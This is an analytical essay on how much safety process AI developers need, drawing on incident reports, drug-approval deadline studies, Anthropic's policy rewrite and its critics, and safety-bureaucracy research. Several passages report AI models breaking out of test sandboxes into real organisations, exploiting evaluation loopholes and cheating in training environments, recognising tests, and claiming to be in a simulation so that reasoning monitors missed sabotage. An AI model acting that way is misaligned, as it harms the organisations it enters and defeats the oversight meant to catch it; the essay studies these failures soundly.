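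OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

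The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine. A faster response plan could have shortened the last two delays but not the first, which was a failure of monitoring. By comparison, the EU's Code of Practice allows at most fifteen days for a first incident report.

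The Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its Astra model because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Thin preparation may therefore save less time than it seems to, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered had no say in that trade-off.

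### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, citing people familiar with the company's testing (Criddle, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

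Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can repeat in hours what once took people weeks, so fewer days doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But they save little time on the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where people explore a model until they find something nobody had thought to test for. The article also relied largely on anonymous sources at one company and described its rush to release one model.

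No public record appears to list how long testers had with each model, so it is hard to say whether testing time has fallen further since. The 2026 evidence is mostly about whether tests still work. Reliable testing before release has become harder, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Models more often recognise when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, another month of the same tests may not help.

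Anthropic has described a queue much like the one in the opening example. Its models learn partly by practising in training environments, which are sets of tasks with a reward for success. If a task has a flaw that lets the model earn the reward by cheating, the model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed a correct automated warning as a false alarm.

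### What deadlines did to drug safety

Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for decades and have reviewed enough drugs for researchers to measure the effect. A 1992 American law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees for reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency accepted decision targets of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for others.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. They counted the safety problems that emerged once patients were using the drugs, and compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

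| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 1% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 5.3% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large.

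FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal later that year. The researchers corrected errors but stood by their main conclusion. The table gives the original estimates, whose direction is more reliable than their size. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines disrupt the last stage of deliberation. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern without formal deadlines. Approvals in several countries surged in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and the drugs approved at those times had more adverse effects.

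Haste is one possible explanation. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them may still be under review in the last two months before the deadline, and they may be riskier however carefully the agency looks at them. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, and difficult drugs should be common among those too.

The research makes it plausible that capable reviewers make worse decisions when a deadline is close, even if their standards haven't changed. But it measures the effect of deadlines, not short reviews, and even a ten-month review can end in a rush. An AI developer that doubled its testing time but announced the release date in advance might therefore still have the problem. Setting the date only after seeing the test results might avoid much of it.

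The size of the effect can't be carried over to AI. FDA reviewers examine evidence that companies have spent years collecting in clinical trials, whereas AI testers have to produce much of their evidence during the test period. A tight schedule therefore leaves them with less data as well as less time to deliberate, which could make its effect worse. On the other hand, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, though it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Researchers also had hundreds of drugs to compare, but there are far fewer frontier models, and the harms that matter most may never have occurred.

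### Why developers plan less for response

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. They have triggers for testing or withholding a model, but few plans for a crisis that involves several organisations, so the important conversations may first take place during the crisis. The email to Services Australia's public inbox, sent almost twelve weeks after the breach, is a fairly good example of this.

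Mengesha's explanation is economic. A developer's ability to respond well benefits governments, other companies and the public, but the developer pays for the staff on standby and loses time when it has to slow down. Each company would therefore like others to bear the cost. A published plan also limits what managers can do later, so managers prefer to keep it vague. Consistent with this, Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to promise to develop protections but seldom specify them in advance.

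Other fields have partly solved the problem by agreeing on procedures beforehand. International health rules oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to negotiate what a warning means during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would all file plans for the same set of scenarios with a registry run by a public authority. They would specify what event would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond they would lose if they failed to act.

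The argument is conceptual, and nobody has tested the registry. Companies could file impressive plans and never rehearse them. Mengesha accepts that prevention should come first for existential risks, since no response helps after an irreversible disaster. The case for moving effort towards response is strongest for harms that spread over days or weeks, where an early warning to the right person can limit the damage.

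A registry would also have to cover unreleased models. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, and Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to it.

### Would a heavier process have prevented these incidents?

An incident that follows thin preparation could also have happened after thorough preparation, and what helps depends on which step was missing. These cases therefore don't show that developers should simply do more.

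Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Doing more of its existing checks would have helped much less. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and six of the 141,006 runs in its July search contained a break-in. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, the sample would have had to cover about 39% of the runs. A reliable review would have had to cover nearly all the transcripts, and there were so many that it would have to be automated.

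Automated review can fail as well. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But the ones that read a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness missed the most worrying incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's premises thought that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

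Hindsight makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's decision to ignore the alert of 27 June seems careless now, but how careless it was depends on how many similar alerts had been false alarms. If only one alert in a thousand is a real emergency, stopping work for every alert would be very disruptive, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them. The team that saw models reach the internet in May has less of an excuse, because it observed an actual breach of the rules.

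Incident counts are also a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and a company that had never searched would appear to have a better record. Successful preparation is even harder to see. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no such attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody would have tried anyway.

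METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. Such investigations take time, as Anthropic's changing account shows. In July, the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, and that it had been too ready to accept what the models said they believed. It blamed this partly on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

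Anthropic has also run an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or its reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Since the training was the main difference between the two versions of the model, this is fairly good evidence that vetting environments prevents some dangerous behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much vetting is enough, because it used only flawed environments, while a developer with weak checks would train on a mixture of sound and flawed ones.

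## What does too much process cost?

Checks on AI models require people who understand the models well, and developers have few such people. A check that never changes a decision still takes up time they could spend on better safety work, so adding more checks can make a developer less safe as well as slower. Too much process can also delay useful changes, keep attention on old dangers, and make people feel safer than they are.

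### How each cost arises

Suppose ten specialists have 2,200 working days a year between them, and a full round of tests and reports takes 300 of those days. With two rounds a year, 1,600 days remain for other work, such as exploring a new model without a fixed test plan. With six rounds, 400 remain. Tripling the number of rounds cuts the time for other work by three quarters. These figures are invented, but Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for moving from checks every three months to checks every six.

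Delay harms safety directly when it holds up a protection. If fixing a faulty filter requires the same two-month sign-off as a new model, people can keep getting past the filter for two more months. Delaying a model also postpones whatever good it would do, and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Some waiting is worthwhile because testers may need the time to find a problem, and it is a pure loss only when nothing they find could change the decision.

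Organisations add safety rules more readily than they remove them, so rules go on addressing old dangers. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that accidents and outside pressure prompt new safety tasks, but hardly anything prompts a review of existing ones. A developer whose models change every few months would collect outdated rules faster than a construction company does.

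Removing rules is also risky. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped all mention of hacking, which the old version had listed as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought hacking likely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, a Claude model became the first to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. In July, Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into real organisations. The deletion shows that a developer needs as good a forecast to remove a rule as to add one, although it didn't cause the break-ins.

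False assurance arises because nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen, so managers look instead at what they can count, such as completed reviews. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) uses the term "fantasy documents" for audits and safety cases that describe a changing system as if it were static. It also reports that in 2008 the oil company BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. Two years later, after six years with supposedly no incidents or injuries, the blowout at BP's Macondo well killed 11 people. The warning alone doesn't show that the excess processes contributed to the blowout.

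### Anthropic's case against its old rules

Anthropic's old policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. A model that reached a given level of ability needed the matching protections, and the company had said it would pause if they were not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argued that some of these requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

Karnofsky begins with a partial success. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of protection because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The models had to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic had to fit filters into the systems that serve customers, handle complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, rule on exemption requests, and get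 other companies that host Claude to follow the same rules. Karnofsky thinks busy teams would have put other work first if the policy had not set a public target, but he was unsure whether the result justified the effort.

The third level also required better security for the model's weights. Much of the work went into limiting how much data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy something as large as a model. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that this focus had led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop a skilled employee with authorised access.

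Claude's break-ins partly fit this worry, since the earliest took place under the old policy. An unchecked internet connection is an ordinary lapse that a company might miss while focusing on a more dramatic threat. However, nothing published shows that the people who could have caught it were busy protecting model weights.

Karnofsky's strongest example is the next two levels, which Anthropic had never defined in detail. Staff generally understood that they would require protection against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. The requirement therefore didn't focus effort as the third level's had. Teams could gamble on long shots, or make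 gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

It also gave Anthropic a stronger incentive not to declare a result dangerous, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt this pressure.

He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. Rules that take this long to revise are likely to be out of date for much of the time they are in force.

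Karnofsky saw the old policy at work, and his account is detailed and partly unflattering to Anthropic, but he is also the main advocate of the new policy. He gave no figures for the staff time the old requirements took, so nobody outside the company can compare that time with what the requirements achieved.

### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, which makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change early was better than quietly ignoring the policy later, and says almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once promised to. But Mowshowitz argues that a company should face consequences for making a promise it should have known it would break, even if breaking it is right.

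There is strong evidence that people took the policy as a promise. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic for doubting the policy and wrote that its conditions for pausing "are very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the first version's text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more binding than they proved to be. Thomas called this poor judgement and accepted some of the blame.

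Hubinger replied that he had been describing the limits set in the policy and had not predicted that they would never move. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That answers a charge of breach of contract, but not the charge that the company benefited from a stronger impression than its words supported.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, thought Anthropic and its staff had benefited from the commitments by using them to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but said its purpose had been to make similar rules easier to put into law.

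Other critics saw the rewrite as part of a pattern. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might already have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Mowshowitz adds that many people once believed Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it did nothing to correct them before doing so. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Karnofsky had written a report recommending "if-then commitments", the approach he now thought was mistaken. Karnofsky has acknowledged helping to design the first such policies and says he expected companies to revise them more easily.

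The critics also object to the new policy itself. In a second post, *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz points out that it contains no gate a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also decides what counts as strong, and Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. Anthropic might also lose the practical ability to pause, since nothing now requires it to stay prepared to do so. Mowshowitz promised to admit error in public if Anthropic ever did pause for long at real cost. The halt in general releases that began on 30 November 2026 may test that promise.

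Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, take a position between the two sides. Their first reaction was negative, and they still think dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Admitting such risks in a report while defending the release would alarm the public less than a pause would. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes no developer can safely slow down alone, it should push harder for regulation.

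Williams and Freund grew more positive when they compared the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. It could instead have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But then it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund therefore prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise openly. Less was lost than the headlines suggested, because the promise had already weakened when the second version considerably widened the escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency".

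Most of these positions are compatible. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Karnofsky mainly disagree about what the company owes the people who believed it.

### How much of the dispute is about the amount of process?

The complaints about the old policy describe several different faults, and a lighter process would have cured few of them.

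| Complaint | Underlying fault | Would less process have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months crowded out thorough ones | Too high a frequency | Yes, and Anthropic made this change in 2024 |
| Protecting weights drew effort away from everyday security | Effort concentrated on one threat | Only if the freed staff had moved to everyday security |
| Staff disagreed about whether the security standard covered skilled insiders | Vague wording | No, it needed a more precise rule |
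| Nobody could build defences against state-backed hackers in time | An infeasible promise | No, the promise itself had to change |
| Declaring a dangerous ability could halt the company | The company judged its own case | No, but an outside judge might have helped |
| Changing the policy took a year | Rigidity | Partly, if fewer people had to agree to a revision |

Only the first complaint is clearly about the amount of process. The rewrite removed the fourfold compute trigger and the commitment to pause, but it added regular Risk Reports, the first of which ran to 104 pages. The policy now relies more on written explanation and less on the power to block a release, which suggests that the firm was not simply trying to reduce paperwork.

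Chris Painter of METR read the change as a sign of too little capacity. He told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. On this reading, Anthropic was underfit because its promises called for more protection than it knew how to provide, and it reduced the promises to match what it could do.

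An infeasible promise does harm even if nobody carries it out. Staff spend time preparing for a standard they don't expect to meet, assessors feel pressure to find that the standard doesn't apply yet, and outsiders lose trust when the company withdraws the promise. A developer could avoid most of these problems by promising less at the start, although a modest promise wouldn't have pushed Anthropic to build its defences against jailbreaks.

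### What research on safety bureaucracy has measured

Industrial safety researchers have complained about excess process for much longer than AI developers have. Dekker (2014) makes the broadest version of the argument in *The bureaucratization of safety*. He argues that as safety work became more specialised and rule-bound from the 1970s, it reduced harm and increased transparency, among other benefits, but also had side effects that undermined safety. Each new initiative achieved less than the one before, staff learned to make the safety figures look good, and organisations became worse at anticipating events that their rules did not cover.

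*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", which is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits and training, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Because prevention is so hard to demonstrate, organisations present evidence of safety work instead. Safety work can therefore increase without preventing more injuries, even when everyone acts in good faith. Rae and Provan still see a use for the extra work, because a company that couldn't show it was doing enough might lose the support it needs to operate. A developer's public risk report may both reduce danger and reassure regulators, but readers can't tell from its length which it does better.

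Both papers are arguments with little measurement. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), Provan, Rae and Dekker later interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours observing them in the field. The professionals did administrative and social tasks, often couldn't say what a task was for, and did no work aimed directly at reducing the risks to workers. This is good evidence of how those 12 people spent their time, but it doesn't establish that anyone was hurt as a result or that safety professionals elsewhere work the same way.

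Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. They define clutter as the waste within a safety activity, and distinguish activities that have no value from useful ones that are too long, irrelevant to the job or hard to use. The distinction matters when a company cuts safety activities, because removing a badly designed check also removes the protection it was meant to give. Raheemy and colleagues say researchers still need more evidence to show that clutter causes serious injuries.

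Other studies contain measurements, but these bear on the question only indirectly. Dekker and Pitzer cite research that ranked safety measures by effectiveness. Support from senior managers and employee involvement came near the top, while written policies, record-keeping and emergency planning came near the bottom. They also cite a study of Finnish industry from 1977 to 1991 in which fatalities were higher where fewer incidents were reported, with a correlation of –.82. The most likely explanation is that dangerous workplaces report less, which is a reason to distrust low incident counts. The finding is little help in deciding how many rules a workplace should have.

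In *Formal and Informal Safety Management*, Mascini, Bacharias and Abaaziz surveyed 265 people at a Dutch energy company. The effect of formal safety management on the accidents people reported depended on how they coped with problems informally, and those informal methods helped the formal system work. The same rules could therefore succeed in one team and fail in another. However, the accidents were self-reported, and the survey covered only one company.

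Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), who are among safety science's leading figures, write in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that the field is stagnating because it has made too little empirical progress. There is good observational evidence that safety organisations accumulate useless work, but the claim that this work makes accidents more likely still rests mostly on argument and individual cases.

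Even the low ranking of emergency planning may not apply to AI developers, who may find a plan much more useful than people on a building site do. Injuries on a building site are familiar, and people there already know whom to call. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach, by contrast, went to a public inbox.

Research on where excess process comes from may apply better to AI. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020) describes how many companies end up with more rules than before when governments stop prescribing details and require them to design suitable safety systems of their own. California's SB 53 similarly requires developers to publish a safety framework but leaves most of its contents to them. If AI developers respond as those companies did, they will create much of their future bureaucracy themselves.

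### Organisations that complied and still failed

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a developer could complete every safety process and still be heading for disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. Even honest, careful people can depart slightly from a safety standard, see nothing bad happen, and come to treat the departure as the new standard.

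The paper names four mechanisms. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. People treat past success as proof of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Overseers gradually become too close to those they oversee. Barkett and colleagues illustrate these mechanisms with three well-documented disasters. The disasters might involve excess process, process that could not change the decision, or commercial pressure.

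Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold could cause the seals to fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. After several delays, there was pressure to launch, and those who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. The review process was hollow because the engineers could object but could not stop the launch, and holding fewer meetings would not have fixed that.

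Commercial pressure is clearest in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing modified an old design to compete with Airbus and to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It gave flight software more and more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. The paperwork was complete, but independent checking was weak because Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns.

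Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, comes closest to being an example of too much process. Operators handled small faults informally because it was impractical to treat every one as a possible crisis. Their habits drifted away from the written procedures, and when a valve stuck open, they could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. A reporting system that staff could have kept up with might have revealed the pattern. But this case fits the paper's main claim least well, because the operators were not in full compliance with the procedures.

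The three therefore suggest that a review protects nobody if the people who want to proceed can overrule it or write it themselves. None of them shows that an organisation failed because it had too much process. OpenAI showed the same weakness on a much smaller scale when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Barkett and colleagues accordingly recommend few new rules. They want written replies to objections, safety staff whose managers aren't responsible for release dates, and evaluators who don't need a developer's permission.

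Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, so, as they acknowledge, the cases can't show how often the same four mechanisms end harmlessly. They also accept that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, and that changes to safety policies could mean either drift or learning. They propose distinguishing the two by checking whether a company's revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or become more permissive and follow competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

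Anthropic's rewrite shows how hard that would be to apply. Karnofsky presented it as a correction of design flaws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic gave up the promise to pause but extended risk reports to some models that only its staff can use. A researcher classifying this revision alone could defend either label. Researchers would learn more from a longer series of revisions, comparing the date of each loosening with the dates of rival releases and new test results. Anthropic's five versions from the first seven months of 2026 could begin such a series.

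## Which error is worse, and how much preparation follows?

A developer that can't work out exactly how much safety work it needs will do too little or too much. Lex Donaldson and Peter Klaas compared these errors, known as underfit and overfit, in a 2009 book chapter. Contingency theorists had traditionally assumed that both do equal harm. In that model, which Klaas sets out in *Towards a concept of dynamic fit in contingency theory*, a firm performs worse the further its structure is, in either direction, from the one that suits its environment. A newer view held that underfit does more damage.

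Donaldson and Klaas separated the effects on benefits from the effects on costs. An invented example shows why that helps. Suppose each unit of structure costs 1 and brings a benefit of 10 until the firm has all it needs, and any further units bring nothing. A firm one unit short saves 1 but loses 10, so it is 9 worse off, while a firm with one unit too many is 1 worse off. If the benefit were only 1.5, a missing unit would leave the firm 0.5 worse off and a surplus unit would still leave it 1 worse off, so overfit would be the worse error. The two errors are equally bad when a needed unit brings exactly twice what it costs.

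The chapter describes underfit as an acute condition and overfit as a chronic one. Growing organisations are prone to underfit, which makes them grow less than they could have. The chapter argues this on theoretical grounds and leaves testing to later studies. If it is right, AI developers, which are growing quickly, are more likely to have too little structure than too much. But an underfit safety process may show no acute symptoms until a severe accident happens.

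### What studies of firms have found

Many studies of fit can't show which error is worse. In *Functional Forms of Fit*, Gebauer (2009) found that some researchers measured only underfit, for instance by asking whether software did everything a task required but not whether it did more. Others measured both errors but discarded the direction in their calculations. Two studies that kept it found weaker effects for overfit, but one of them measured satisfaction with mobile information systems, and users seldom have to pay for features they don't need. Gebauer's everyday examples differ on which error is worse. A glove that is too loose still gives some protection and one that is too tight may give none, but a vehicle too large for a road can't use it at all.

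Research on supply chains is more relevant because it covers preparations such as spare stock and spare manufacturing capacity. A firm is overfit if it can respond to much more variation than its market produces, and underfit if it can't respond to enough. *Fits and misfits of supply chain flexibility to environmental uncertainty* (Luo and Yu, 2016) surveyed 212 Chinese manufacturers and found that underfit hurt performance more than the same degree of overfit. It measured performance by customer loyalty, according to a summary in *The impact of supply chain fit on business and innovation performance* (Zimmermann, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021).

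The same summary reports that Wagner, Grosse-Ruyken and Erhun's *The link between supply chain fit and financial performance of the firm*, a survey of 259 American and European manufacturers, found the opposite result, with overfit firms having lower returns on assets than underfit ones. Grosse-Ruyken's earlier dissertation, *Supply Chain Fit* (2009), also covered 259 manufacturers and used four financial measures. The table shows by how many percentage points misfit firms trailed well-matched firms that sold the same type of product.

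| Measure | Overfit (73 firms) | Underfit (23 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 5 | 4 |
| Return on capital employed | 12 | 16 |
| Sales growth | 4 | 4 |
| Profit margin before interest and tax | 4 | 2 |

Overfit looks worse on two measures, and underfit looks worse on one. Grosse-Ruyken did not test whether the differences between the columns were larger than chance would produce, and 23 firms is a small group.

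Zimmermann and colleagues studied 150 Brazilian manufacturers and found no significant difference in business performance between overfit and underfit firms, which averaged 3.89 and 3.79 on a seven-point scale. Well-matched firms averaged about 5. Only 16 firms were underfit, too few to reveal a moderate difference. The researchers also identified misfits by subtracting a firm's responsiveness score from its uncertainty score, which makes sense only if a 3 on one scale is equivalent to a 3 on the other.

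These studies give fairly good evidence that misfit is harmful but don't establish which kind is worse. The answer may depend on who is affected. Customers notice when a firm can't deliver, whereas its owners pay for idle capacity, which would explain why customer loyalty suffered more from underfit and return on assets more from overfit. In AI safety, the public is in a similar position to the customers, because it suffers if a developer prepares too little but pays only part of the cost of the extra preparation if the developer prepares too much.

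### A stock-planning calculation

Shops have to choose how much to stock before they know how much they will sell. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55 each, sells them for $80, and marks down leftovers to $40. It loses $25 in profit for each ornament it could have sold but didn't stock, and $15 for each one left over. The shop expects to sell between five and eight.

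The shop should keep adding ornaments to its order as long as the next one makes money on average. A seventh has a 55% chance of selling, so ordering it brings an average gain of 0.55 × $25 − 0.45 × $15 = $7. An eighth has only a 25% chance of selling, and ordering it would lose $5 on average. The shop should therefore order seven.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let C<sub>u</sub> be the cost of each missing unit, C<sub>o</sub> the cost of each surplus unit, and F(Q) the probability that Q units will be enough. The University of Athens' *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* derive the best Q by finding where the average total cost stops falling:

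(C<sub>o</sub> + C<sub>u</sub>) F(Q) − C<sub>u</sub> = 0, so F(Q) = C<sub>u</sub> / (C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>o</sub>)

The rule also applies to capacity. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products*, a manufacturer expects demand of 350 units, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical forecast error) of 100. Shortages cost it 7.5 times as much as surpluses, so it should plan for a capacity of 469 units.

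Suppose a developer expects to need 10 units of safety preparation, such as weeks of specialist testing, and its forecast follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If each missing unit is nine times as bad as each surplus unit, the developer should prepare for the 90th percentile of need, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The table shows the best amount for this and other ratios.

| Cost of a missing unit : cost of a surplus unit | Percentile to prepare for | Best amount, standard deviation 2 | Best amount, standard deviation 4 |
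|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10th | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 : 1 | 90th | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| 99 : 1 | 99th | 14.7 | 19.3 |

Greater unpredictability calls for more preparation only if preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If the two errors are equally bad, greater unpredictability doesn't change how much a developer should prepare, and if preparing too much is worse, the developer should prepare less. So people who agree that AI progress is unpredictable can disagree about how much to prepare, because they disagree about how bad each error is.

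Faster progress, by contrast, raises the expected need. If models change twice as often and each change needs as much work as before, that need rises from 10 to 20. If the standard deviation is still 2 and each unit of shortfall is still nine times as bad as a unit of excess, the best amount of preparation rises to 22.6, so the developer needs much more capacity but the same safety margin of 2.6.

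The example also shows how unequal the two errors can be. With a standard deviation of 2, and a loss of 9 for each unit of shortage and 1 for each unit of surplus, preparing the best amount still leaves an average loss of 3.5. Planning for the average need means preparing 2.6 units less than the best amount, which raises the average loss to 8.0. Preparing 2.6 units more than the best amount raises it only to 5.2.

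A developer has to forecast capabilities for the time when its preparations will be ready. Klaas describes firms that accept a misfit with their current environment because they expect that environment to change. A safety team that looks too large for today's models may be the right size for the models that will exist once its new members are trained.

### What the calculation leaves out

A shop that runs out of ornaments can order more next year. The rule minimises average cost over many such seasons, and preparing for the 90th percentile means falling short one time in ten. If twelve new models each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one shortfall would be 72%. This would be tolerable if every shortfall were small and reversible, but not if one could be a catastrophe. To keep the chance of any shortfall across all twelve to 10%, the developer would need to prepare 14.8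 units for each model instead of 12.6, or 19.5 instead of 15.1 if the standard deviation were 4.

An irreversible disaster justifies more preparation than its immediate damage alone would. A developer can correct its forecast and safeguards after a reversible accident, but, as Stelling and colleagues argue, an irreversible disaster would remove that chance to learn.

However, if the loss from a shortage is infinite, then under the rule the developer would have to prepare for the 100th percentile. A normal distribution has no such point, so no amount of preparation would be enough. Excess caution can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient who dies before a delayed model helps find a treatment. A developer therefore needs to decide how large a chance of disaster it will accept. All twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining this tolerance.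 A developer that doesn't state a tolerance still reveals one by how much it prepares. If it plans for the average case, it is acting as though shortage and surplus were equally bad.

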